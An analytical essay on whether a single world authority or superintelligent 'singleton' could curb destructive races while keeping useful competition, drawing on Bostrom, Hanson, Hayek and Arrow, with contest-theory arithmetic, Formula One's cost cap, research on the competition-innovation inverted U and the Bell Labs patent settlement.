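# Can a singleton keep the benefits of competition while forbidding destructive races?

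## What is a singleton, and what might be lost if it ended competition?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) says this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

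All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is the main reason for wanting one. Many of these problems are destructive races, in which each rival gains by spending or risking more, but all end up worse off than if all had held back. Arms races are the clearest example. Bostrom notes that they are costly even when no war follows, and future weapons could make them fatal to everyone.

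A scramble for space would work in a similar way. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists spreading from star to star, each colony launching "seeds" towards the next. If nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, selection leaves only the colonists with the highest sustainable average speed near the leading edge, whatever their ancestors set out to do. This result requires only weak assumptions about technology and the light-speed limit on travel. The worry is that colonists would gain speed by burning resources that could have served better purposes. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought's proposal for policing the settlement of space, leaves open how much they would waste, because nobody knows whether colonists could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to gain from it.

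Selection can also change the competitors. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi imagines digital minds that are easy to copy and modify. Under uncontrolled competition, the minds that do their jobs best would spread, and traits with no economic use would disappear, much as whales lost their feet. In an extreme version, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. A singleton could change which traits are profitable, for example through taxes and subsidies.

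Assadi's historical precedent is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per area than foraging, so farmers outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over land. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. On this reading of the evidence, which Assadi calls plausible but does not treat as settled, most of humanity ended up with a way of life that most people would have refused if given the choice.

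### What competition does

An agency strong enough to stop such races could stop other kinds of rivalry too, perhaps without meaning to. To judge what might be lost, we can separate four things competition does.

The most familiar benefit of competition is incentive. People work harder and waste less when a rival may take their customers. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the English translation of a 1968 lecture, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this account easily misleads. He thought the most important function of prices is to show people what to produce, and that motivating them to work hard comes second.

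This leads to Hayek's central argument, that competition is a way of discovering facts. An examination or a call for bids on a government contract would be absurd if the organiser already knew the result, and Hayek applies the same reasoning to markets. Textbook theory takes it as given which goods are scarce, what they are worth and who can make them cheaply, but people learn these facts through competition. A planner could not collect them beforehand, because much of the relevant knowledge is a person's ability to spot an opportunity once prices show where to look, and nobody can write that down in full and send it to a ministry. It follows that competition is useful only so far as its results are unpredictable, and that it must disappoint some of the people who take part.

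Hayek grants that competition would be a very wasteful way of adjusting to the facts if somebody knew them all, and a superintelligent singleton might know far more than any ministry. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt 2013), a reappraisal of Hayek's case for markets, separates the claim that competition makes the best use of knowledge scattered through society from the claim that it creates new knowledge through innovation. Greater intelligence and better surveillance weaken the first claim more than the second. A singleton might gather what people already know and still need experiments to find out what nobody knows yet, unless it could predict their results well enough to skip them.

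Competition also replaces those who fail. A successful rival shows that something can be done better and forces everyone whose income depends on the market to copy the improvement or give way. Hayek calls this a kind of impersonal coercion and thinks it is a major reason people dislike competing. He also thinks it changes habits that no instruction or command could.

Finally, competition preserves alternatives in case the leading method is wrong. Few people can tell whether a method is the best available while it is winning, and those who have pursued other methods have a replacement ready. Hayek worried that if majorities, above all in poor countries, could prevent the few from experimenting, competition would stop working as a discovery procedure. A single authority with the power to block experiments would do the same damage.

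Hayek admits that nobody can test the merits of competition in the cases where they matter. If the facts are unknown, an observer cannot say what share of them competition has uncovered. We can only ask whether societies that rely on competition discover more than societies that do not, and Hayek believes the history of civilisation shows that they do. That comparison is loose, since such societies differ in many other ways. Under a singleton even a loose comparison would be impossible, because there would be no second society to look at.

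### The case against a singleton

Bostrom made much of this case himself. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, the presence of other states limits the harm. They may overtake or invade it, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science filter in from abroad, and more successful societies give its reformers and revolutionaries a model to point to. In a bad singleton none of these correctives would operate, and a whole civilisation would go wrong at once. Bostrom also allows that surveillance and other security technologies could make a singleton stable for ever, so the mistake might be permanent.

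The economist Bryan Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, argues that the rulers of a global totalitarian state would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. They could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even suit them, since a ban on all change is easier to apply correctly than a ban on only the changes that endanger the regime.

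*Will World Government Rot?* (Hanson, 2021) raises the possibility that global governance could decay even without becoming tyrannical. Its clearest mechanism comes from software. Programmers add features and adapt a system to new hardware in haphazard ways, and each change creates more links between parts that used to be separate. These links make the next change harder, until the owners throw the system away and write a new one. Legal codes seem to grow tangled in a similar way, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Hanson also lists a political concern from earlier writing on world government, that as the threat of outside competition weakens, politicians are freer to fight over internal spoils, suppress dissent and entrench themselves.

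Hanson puts all of this as a question and supports it with analogies that do not all support the same conclusion. A study he cites found that the rate at which firms die does not depend on their age, although older firms grow more slowly. In 2023 he added a paper reporting that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. Most of his decaying systems also have plenty of outside rivals. Firms and computer programs decay amid fierce competition, and their rivals replace them. Earth's biosphere, his leading example of a system that keeps accumulating innovations, has no outside rival. It renews itself because organisms and species inside it die and others take their place. The analogies therefore suggest that a world without outside rivals will decay if its parts cannot fail and be replaced. This is a narrower and more useful claim than that every such world must decay, which the analogies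 do not establish.

A superintelligent singleton might govern far better than Rome did, but *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that better government carries its own risk. Hanson, who has invented a mechanism of government that he hopes will prove vastly more competent than existing ones, suggests that weak government may be a large part of why the past had so much competition, and why cultures that worked badly lost ground to cultures that worked better. Competent government lets a place function with less competition, so its culture can become more dysfunctional before anything stops it. He expects places that use their new power for sound goals to improve quickly, and the rest to get worse faster. In the long run he thinks this variety would be highly adaptive, meaning that the better-adapted societies would survive and spread. But that requires many societies, and under a singleton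 there would be no other society to take over if its goals turned out to be bad.

Hanson's *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* argues that even a singleton that managed competition well within its borders would be tempted to ban interstellar colonies or control them tightly. An independent colony could let its population explode or its values drift, and its firms could outcompete industries at home, bringing back the unmanaged competition that the authorities had worked to end. The essay is speculative and partly an invitation to storytellers, but the incentive it describes is ordinary. Whoever can prevent destructive races can also keep out unwelcome newcomers, and will often see little difference between the two.

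### The reply, and its difficulty

Bostrom replies that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and meddlesome as large human bureaucracies, though some singletons might be. A singleton could use evolutionary methods to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals, and a good one might maintain different societies within it as insurance against its own mistakes.

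He describes a form of managed competition, meaning rivalry in which one overseer sets the rules, entry conditions and stakes, and can change them. The overseer, who also enforces the rules, could be a singleton, a state, a head office or the organiser of a contest.

In one minimal version, worked out by Forethought, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". It would protect property rights, prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and otherwise let the colonists govern themselves. Forethought concedes that this could lock in a bad code and that identical nightwatchmen might all share the same bug. Varying the designs would reduce the risk of a shared bug, but more designs would also make it likelier that at least one was flawed, and a single flawed one could fail to stop a rogue colony. Even the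 enforcer's design therefore involves a trade-off between diversity and security. Forethought would probably oppose its own scheme if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

A singleton is also only one possible way to prevent destructive competition. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and names three conditions that might each prevent it. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but do harm in the long run. Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same without a central ruler, as when the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots, rotated through them and policed the arrangement themselves. And if defence were much easier than attack, and remained so, communities could ignore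 their competitors and live as they liked, as foragers on remote islands did before ships could reach them.

Assadi thinks it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future with none of the three in place. If so, the probability of such a future has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

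If we put each factor at one half, the chance is at least one in eight, before any deduction for the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI systems first. This is only a lower bound because meeting a condition guarantees nothing. A world government makes it possible to choose the future, but it may still choose badly, fail to choose, or break up into competing states.

Assadi's definition allows managed competition. Firms can compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that humanity has chosen, as long as somebody set up the competition deliberately and for a purpose. For Hayek, however, that purpose is the source of the problem. He distinguishes an organisation, in which someone directs everything towards a single ranking of goals and only the managers' knowledge shapes decisions, from a market order, which has no goals of its own and can use what every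 participant knows. An overseer that creates competition to serve its own ends risks building an organisation while believing it has built a market order.

The risk is not certain to materialize, because Hayek's own examples include contests with sponsors. An examination board can stage a real contest as long as it does not know the result in advance and accepts it afterward. Whether a singleton's internal rivalry would be real in this sense depends on how the overseer runs it. Five tests of genuine competition follow from the functions described above. Existing markets do not fully pass all five, since governments rescue large banks and license doctors, so the tests are best read as matters of degree.

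- Losers really lose: those who fail give up resources or position, and the overseer does not quietly make good the loss.
- Newcomers can enter without the overseer approving their idea.
- Results or users decide who wins, whatever the overseer thinks of the contestants.
- Rivals are independent of one another, so that one error does not run through all of them.
- The rules stay put, even when the overseer dislikes the outcome.

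## Can an overseer stop harmful races without stopping useful rivalry?

An overseer that wants to end destructive races but leave other rivalry alone must be able to tell the two apart. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how destructive races arise. Competitors compete on one measure, such as profit or number of offspring, and one of them finds that it can do better by giving up something else of value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest must copy them or disappear. Once everyone has copied, relative positions are about the same as before, but the sacrificed value is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, rats live on an island with limited food. A sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging outbreeds the artists, and after a few generations no rat makes art.

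Alexander says spare resources, physical limits and coordination have helped keep such traps in check, but he expects technology to weaken these restraints. He hopes for a "Gardener", in effect a benevolent singleton that pursues human values and is strong enough to stop the traps.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, finds this too pessimistic because Alexander seems to assume that people are entirely selfish. That objection is fair where people choose how hard to compete, but weaker where competition decides who survives and multiplies, because a selfish minority would then grow. Another reply, *Moloch*, asks whether a competitor can win by excelling on one measure or needs at least a minimum on several. A politician who can win on appearance alone may drop substance, but one who also needs voters who care about substance has to keep some. If this is right, an overseer may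 sometimes need only to make sure people notice what competitors are giving up. For example, Alexander imagines coffee planters who raise their yields with a toxic pesticide, which benefits them only while customers do not know about it.

### What a race costs

To estimate how much a race wastes, economists often use a model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. The economist Luis Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets it out in a general form. In the simplest version, each of *n* rivals chooses an amount of effort *x*, which costs one unit of money per unit of effort. A rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort:

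p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Its expected payoff is p₁V − x₁, where V is the value of the prize. A rival keeps adding effort as long as one more unit raises its expected winnings by more than one. If the rivals are identical, they reach an equilibrium, in which none of them gains by changing its effort alone, when each spends

x = (n − 1)V / n²

With ten rivals and a prize worth 100, each spends 9, and together they spend 90. Each has a one-in-ten chance of the prize, so it expects to win 10 and keep 1 after spending. If the overseer caps spending at 4.5 each, everyone still has a one-in-ten chance, and the rivals save 45 between them. All ten would vote for this cap, but each would exceed it if it could, because when everyone spends 4.5, a little extra spending by one rival raises its expected winnings by twice the extra amount.

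Real waste may be larger, because people in laboratory versions of the Tullock contest routinely spend more than the theory predicts, according to Dickson and coauthors. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* covers a harsher contest, in which the highest spender always wins. In that contest, the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth in 44% to 50% of cases, depending on how many rivals there are, although their average total spending does not exceed the prize's value.

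This assumes that effort only changes the odds. Suppose each unit of effort also brings outsiders benefits worth 1.5. The cap still saves the rivals 45, but outsiders lose 67.5, so net value falls by 22.5. In general, if outsiders gain *s* from each unit of effort, this cap changes net value by 45 × (1 − *s*), so it does good only when *s* is below 1.

An overseer can see how hard rivals are working but cannot infer *s* from that. Ten firms striving to win a monopoly licence may look much like ten firms striving to find a vaccine. Corchón concludes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop many contests of the first kind but might subsidise research and development. Contests held to obtain an invention are meant to elicit more effort. China's campaign against ruinous price wars also depends on the unknown value of *s*, since the low prices that exhaust producers benefit buyers.

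A cap can also remove the more efficient rival's advantage. In Corchón's version with unequal rivals, the more efficient ones put in more effort and win more often. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and one can produce effort at a third of the other's cost. With no limit, each spends 18.75 and the efficient one wins three times in four. If the overseer limits each to 5 units of effort, each wins half the time. If it instead limits each to spending 9, the efficient rival still produces three times as much effort and wins three times in four, while total spending falls by about half. A limit on spending can therefore preserve selection for efficiency where a limit on effort would remove it.

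An overseer can also make a contest less intense by having the result depend less on effort. *Balancing Selection Efficiency and Societal Costs in Selective Contests* (2024) considers mixtures of contest and lottery, in which a higher rank improves the chance of selection but does not guarantee it. Contestants then have less reason to exhaust themselves, but the overseer will sometimes fail to select the most able.

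### Taxing a strategy instead of banning it

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers what an overseer should do about competition among uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Uploads might find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and even decisions about their own lives from specialised modules than to keep these abilities themselves. Those that did so would gradually outcompete those that refused. At the extreme, as in Assadi's account, no conscious minds would be left. In a milder scenario the workers remain conscious, but endless drudgery replaces humour, love, art and play. Bostrom does not predict either outcome, but he argues that past progress gives no strong reason to rule them out.

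Bostrom calls the minds that keep these qualities "eudaemonic", and first asks whether an overseer could protect them by preventing other types from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random mutations, but new types could still emerge from learning, enhancement and new combinations of modules. Stopping those as well might require a completely static society, which he thinks undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up their leisure if that helped them multiply.

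He therefore prefers to change which types prosper. A ban on outsourcing would be simple but crude, because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many productive tasks. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the greatest returns, and the overseer could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive. Many other agents would be harmless or useful, and the overseer could leave them alone unless they threatened to shrink the space in which eudaemonic minds can live.

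Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not achieve this on its own. Powerful competitors might steal from eudaemonic minds or get laws passed that favour themselves. The eudaemonic population's values might drift. The survival of eudaemonic minds is also a public good, so each person who wants it has a reason to let others pay for it.

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could carry out the policy for long. A state that taxed its most productive strategies would fall behind states that did not, and selection would resume among the states. Leaders who foresaw this might drop the policy even earlier. A singleton has no outside rival to fall behind. The argument is sound, but it depends partly on how Bostrom defines a singleton. He counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, so the strong coordination that Assadi treats as an alternative to world government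 might qualify too. The policy needs enforcement everywhere, and a single ruler is only one way to provide it.

Setting the tax is a harder problem. The overseer would have to know which minds are conscious and which activities are valuable for their own sake, and predict how much outsourcing endangers them. If it misjudged which minds are conscious, it could end up forever subsidising minds that only appear to enjoy themselves.

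### What the overseer has to know

What an overseer needs to know depends on whether it uses caps, taxes, bans or liability, meaning a rule that whoever causes harm must pay for it afterwards.

| Instrument | What the overseer must know | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | How much effort in total is too much, and how to measure it | A low cap destroys useful effort |
| Tax or subsidy | The harm or benefit of one more unit of effort | Effort overshoots if the prize is worth more than the overseer thought |
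| Ban | That no use of the activity is worth its harm | Good uses disappear along with bad ones |
| Liability | Afterwards, who caused which harm and how large it was | Nobody can trace, repair or pay for the harm |

The contest with ten rivals shows how a cap and a tax differ. A tax of 1 on each unit of effort doubles its cost, so each rival cuts its effort from 9 to 4.5, the same as under the cap. The rivals still spend 90 in total, but half of it now goes to the overseer, who can use it for something useful. If the overseer has misjudged the prize and it is really worth 200, the cap still holds total effort at 45, but under the tax total effort rises back to 90. A cap is therefore safer when too much effort would be catastrophic. A tax is better when the main worry is losing good uses of the activity, because those who gain most from it can pay the tax and continue.

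Liability requires the least foresight from an overseer, because competitors usually know more about their own methods and the prospect of paying damages gives them a reason to look for dangers. But liability cannot deter a competitor who is unable to pay, and nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Bostrom combines separate tax codes for most agents with, perhaps, an outright ban on creating the most dangerous ones. That combination seems right for a singleton, because a ban depends on a single judgement about extreme harm, which is easier to get right than a tax rate for every activity.

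### Sport as rivalry under one authority

Sports leagues have long restrained their contests to improve them. *The Economic Design of Sporting Contests* (Szymanski, 2003) reviews research on their methods, including prize distribution, revenue sharing, salary caps and draft rules, which govern how clubs acquire new players. Leagues have a special reason to restrain strong clubs, because much of a league's appeal lies in uncertain results, and a club that hires every good player damages the product it sells.

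Comparisons between leagues do not settle how well the restraints work. Bourg reports in *Socio-economics of sport* that the five most successful clubs have won 46% of titles in the NFL, the American football league, which strongly equalises talent, and 73% in the NBA, the basketball league, which has a flexible salary cap. This is consistent with stricter limits spreading success more widely. But Major League Baseball does not control payrolls, which differ by about five to one, compared with three to one in the NBA, and its top five clubs have still won a slightly smaller share of titles than the NBA's, at 70%. The effect of pay limits may also depend on other rules. *The Combined Effect of Salary Restrictions and Revenue Sharing in Sports Leagues*, by Dietl, Lang and Rathke, found in a theoretical model that the effect on competitive balance depends crucially on how salary restrictions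 and revenue sharing are combined.

Formula One motor racing can be compared before and after 2021, when it introduced a cap on team costs. In 2019, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), the champions, Mercedes, spent about $484 million and received about $177 million in prize money, while Williams spent $141 million, received $60 million and came last. Under the rules of the FIA (2024), the sport's governing body, the cap is meant to promote competitive balance, fairness and the financial stability of teams. It limits only "certain costs", and each team decides how to divide its money within the limit.

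Formula One has changed its cost cap repeatedly. It first planned a cap of $175 million but cut it to $145 million for 2021 because of the pandemic, and to $140 million for 2022, according to F1Technical's *The evolution of Formula One's Cost Cap*. The cap later fell to $135 million. RACER's *Why F1 is still a game of haves vs have nots* (2026) puts it at $215 million for 2026, but part of that rise reflects reorganised financial rules and the cost of new technical regulations, so it does not measure how far the limit has loosened.

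A special office audits the teams' accounts, can open full investigations and acts on alleged breaches. The FIA's *Cost Cap Administration* page lists agreements with Red Bull and AMR GP, the company behind the Aston Martin team, over breaches in 2021. It also lists agreements with Alpine and Honda under the separate financial rules for engine makers in 2023. A spending cap therefore needs an overseer that can inspect the competitors' accounts, which a singleton presumably could.

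The effect on the racing is less clear. *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, a master's thesis by Foghsgaard and Nymand, used every race from 1998 to 2023 to measure balance within races, within seasons and from one season to the next. It found the effect of the financial rules ambiguous. The data include only three seasons under the cap, and in the second of these every team had to design a new generation of car. People in the sport also disagree. McLaren's Zak Brown, in GPFans' *Team boss reveals why F1 cost cap is WORKING*, pointed to better qualifying results from teams near the back. The former team boss Otmar Szafnauer, in GPFans' *Landmark F1 rule change branded a FAILURE by former team chief*, complained that the cap had divided the grid.

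RACER's account suggests why a cap might help weak teams survive without helping them win. Williams no longer struggles to cover its immediate expenses and can justify investment. But the large teams built their facilities over a decade or more of much higher spending, and they keep those facilities under a cap on annual costs. The cap can even protect their advantage, because a team that wants to catch up has to spend faster than the leaders. The FIA responded with extra allowances for capital spending from 2021 to 2024, with $6 million for Red Bull, Mercedes and Ferrari and $13 million for McLaren, Alpine and Aston Martin. A singleton that capped a race between established firms and newcomers would face the same problem.

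### When rivals move the race elsewhere

Rivals may get around any such limit by competing in another way. In the Tullock contest, whether they do depends on how much the other way costs. Suppose the ten rivals have a second method that works as well as the first but costs more. Under the cap of 4.5, one more unit of effort is worth about 2 to a rival, so nobody will use the second method if it costs more than 2 per unit. If it costs 1.5 per unit, each rival adds 1.5 units of it. Total spending is then 67.5, and the cap saves 22.5 instead of 45.

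A looser cap of 6 units each would do better here. The second method would no longer be worth using, total spending would be 60 and the saving would rise to 30. A complete ban on the first method would save nothing, because the rivals would move entirely to the more expensive method, get less effort for their money and still spend 90 between them. Hausken (2016) modelled contests with several kinds of effort and also found cases in which both rivals use a method they would jointly prefer to exclude. Closing off a method can therefore help, but only if the remaining ones are costly enough or do enough good for outsiders.

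An overseer may want rivals to switch from one method of competing to another. If the first method pollutes a river and the second improves the product, the switch is a success even if the rivals spend as much as before.

A race is most troublesome when it shifts to winning favours from the overseer. Whoever sets caps, taxes and subsidies can grant favours, and Corchón's examples of contests include lobbying governments and influencing juries. He also shows that in a market with a straight-line demand curve, a monopoly destroys a quarter of the value the market could create. If firms spend the whole monopoly profit on fighting for the monopoly, the loss rises to three quarters. Corchón notes that this assumption is extreme, but the result means that a singleton could end a race between firms by granting one of them an exclusive right and lose more in the struggle for that right than it saved.

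A singleton with perfect surveillance could block useful inventions if it tried to close every loophole, because an overseer often cannot tell whether a method it had not foreseen is an invention or an evasion until someone has tried it. Formula One's budget cap handles this problem better than a list of approved methods would, because a team can pursue an idea the FIA has never considered as long as its spending stays within the cap.

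## How much competition does innovation need?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about how much rivalry invention needs. Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought price competition among small sellers of the same product mattered far less than competition from new products and methods, which can ruin an established firm. Developing these is expensive and often fails. A large firm can fund the work from its profits, and has a reason to do so if it can delay copying by rivals. If rivals immediately copied every invention and sold it at cost, inventors could not recover what they spent. On this view, a singleton that ended much of today's rivalry might lose little innovation.

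In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) agreed that a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer against failure, though imperfectly. But he showed that a secure monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor who licenses it to competing sellers, because the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect.

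Suppose buyers demand Q = 100 − P units at a price of P, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from 60 to 50.

- A monopolist facing this demand does best with a price halfway between its cost and 100. Before the invention it charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 20 × 20 = 400. Afterwards it charges 75, sells 25 units and earns 25 × 25 = 625. The invention is worth 225 to it.
- Competing sellers charge 60, which is their cost, and sell 40 units. An outside inventor can charge them a royalty of up to 10 per unit before they go back to the old method. The invention is worth 40 × 10 = 400 to the inventor.
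- A planner who counts everyone's welfare would sell at cost. The buyers' surplus, which is the value of the goods to them minus what they pay, is then half the square of the quantity. It rises from 40²/2 = 800 to 50²/2 = 1,250, so the invention is worth 450 to the planner.

If the invention costs 300 to develop, the inventor and the planner will develop it, but the monopolist will not. If it costs 425, only the planner will.

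The size of the invention also matters. The second row below repeats the calculation for an invention that cuts the unit cost from 60 to 10.

| Unit cost falls from 60 to | Worth to a monopolist | Worth to an inventor facing competing sellers | Worth to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 450 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 3,250 |

With the larger invention, the monopolist's disadvantage reaches its maximum of 400, the whole of its old profit. But the disadvantage is proportionally smaller, because the outside inventor gains 1.8 times as much as the monopolist from the small invention and only 1.25 times as much from the large one. The inventor's share of the value that the planner counts also drops, from 89% to 62%. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions, because buyers receive part of the benefit and the inventor cannot charge them for it.

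Arrow's model of monopoly is an extreme case in which only the monopolist can invent. Arrow would class a temporary monopoly that newcomers can overturn as closer to competition, so his result does not contradict Schumpeter's account of innovators who hold the market briefly and then lose it. He also set aside copying. If a monopolist can keep more of an invention's value than a competitive inventor can, that advantage works against the replacement effect.

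### What a benevolent singleton would lack

On this model, a benevolent singleton has more motive to innovate than anyone in the market, because it counts the gains to users and so values the invention at 450. A singleton that cared only about its own revenue would have the same motive as the monopolist. The objection that a benevolent singleton would stop innovating therefore has to rest on what it knows, how well it disciplines the people who do the work, or whether it tries enough different approaches.

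Arrow himself saw a large role for central funding. Sharing a discovery costs almost nothing, so its ideal price is close to zero, but at that price nobody would fund research for profit. He concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or another agency not guided by profit and loss, to finance invention. Competing firms also have reason to hide results that other research teams need, whereas a singleton could require every team to publish.

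The example assumes that the planner knows the invention will work and how much it will save. Hayek thought only competition could supply that kind of knowledge. Arrow's advice for dealing with uncertainty was to fund many approaches at the start of a research programme, when they look about equally promising, and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This doesn't require separate owners, but it does require a funder willing to pay for approaches that it expects to fail. Arrow reported an argument by the economist C. J. Hitch that governments are biased against risky research and centralise it too much.

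In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Hitch described how this happens. Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps would announce in general terms what kind of aircraft it wanted. Any company could build a prototype with its own money. The Air Corps flew the prototypes and gave the winner a production contract, while the losers lost what they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, the Air Force usually chose among drawings and reimbursed even the cost of preparing them. Companies naturally tended to promise too much, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals. Once chosen, the winner had no rival, so officials supervised its work closely to make up for the lack of competitive pressure.

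Hitch did not measure the damage, and he acknowledged why the change had happened. A new vehicle now cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which was more than a company could risk and perhaps more than the government could pay for twice. A singleton would be richer, but it would also be tempted to save money by choosing a winner before anyone had built anything.

### The inverted U

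Arrow compared a protected monopoly with perfect competition, and most industries lie between the two. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) argues that innovation is highest in the middle of the range, so a graph of innovation against competition looks like an upside-down U.

In the model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms earn 50 each if they collude fully on price, and nothing if they compete as hard as they can.

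For a firm level with its rival, moving ahead adds 50 to its profit under full collusion and 100 under full competition. Tougher competition therefore gives it more reason to innovate, which the economists call the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition has the opposite effect on a laggard because it reduces the reward for innovating, which is called the Schumpeterian effect. Catching up adds 50 to the laggard's profit if the firms will then collude, but nothing at first if they will compete fiercely, although it does give the laggard a chance to take the lead later.

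The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how many industries are level, meaning that their firms have similar technology. When competition is weak, laggards catch up quickly and level firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries are level and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, one of the level firms soon takes the lead and laggards are slow to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition slows innovation. With other assumptions about how easily laggards can copy, the same model gives a curve that only rises or only falls, so theory alone cannot establish the inverted U.

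To test it, Aghion and colleagues used 311 firms listed in London, grouped into 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents and gave more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition as one minus the average profit margin in the industry, after deducting the cost of capital, so that a value of 1 means no profit at all. If *c* is this measure, their preferred estimate is

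ln(expected patents) = 387.46*c* − 204.55*c*² + industry and year effects

The curve peaks when *c* is about 0.947, a profit margin of roughly 5%, which is close to that of the median industry in the data. Moving one standard deviation from the peak reduces patents by about 10%. The fitted losses are much larger near the extremes, about 70% at a margin of 13% and 31% at a margin of 1%.

Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. The economists therefore used changes in competition that came from privatisation, the European single market and the decisions of Britain's competition authority, and the curve barely changed. When they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, in a much smaller sample, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

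The inverted U does not appear everywhere. Aamir Hashmi, in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013), repeated the British analysis with listed American manufacturers, using exchange rates to isolate outside changes in competition, and found a mildly negative relationship. He showed that a modified version of the model could fit both countries if firms in American industries were less often technologically level than those in British ones. The British curve therefore can't be used to find the best amount of competition elsewhere.

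Extending the curve to a world without rivals would be a larger mistake. The least competitive industry in the British data was office and computing machinery in 1973, with a margin of 13%, and many of the firms in the sample operated in international markets. Even in the model, "low competition" means that two firms collude on price while each remains free to innovate and overtake the other without permission. The evidence is about how strongly independent firms should compete. A singleton could weaken that competition considerably and stay within the range that economists have studied, as long as the firms remained independent.

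Other kinds of pressure might replace some of the missing competition. In an earlier version of their work, Aghion and colleagues predicted that firms under more pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and reported that the British data supported this. An overseer could impose this kind of pressure, as long as firms believed it would let them go bankrupt.

### Opening a monopolist's laboratory

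Bell Labs is the usual example of a monopoly that invented a great deal. It was the research arm of the Bell System, which provided nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States and most local service. Its staff, who numbered 6,000 in 1950, invented the transistor and the solar cell. A 1956 court settlement gave outsiders free use of its work, which made it possible to study the effects.

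The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing company, from the rest of the system. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up, and the settlement left Bell whole. It required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties and barred it from industries other than telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts 7,820 patents that became free to use, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. Because the settlement changed access to the patents but not the structure of the industry, the researchers could study the effect of access by itself.

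Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. In the first five years, citations rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, old companies by only about 6%. Bell's own follow-on work declined, but by less than others' work increased. The published version of the study (2020) compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners. Citations to the two groups had moved together before 1956, according to the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), and they converged again around 1960 or 1961, roughly when the Bell patents expired.

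The increase happened entirely outside telecommunications, although 42% of Bell's patents were in that field. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to Bell's control over customers. Its operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. A newcomer could use Bell's technology for free and still have no customers. In other industries, Bell did not control the buyers, so small firms could sell products based on the same patents.

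A singleton could copy the successful half of this arrangement by running a large laboratory and giving away the results. The other half suggests that sharing knowledge does little for newcomers if the overseer also decides whose products people may use. The study is a limited guide to permanent policy because citations measure innovation only indirectly. The settlement also freed patents on work that Bell had already done, so the study cannot show how much private inventors would invest if they expected to have to give away their future patents too.

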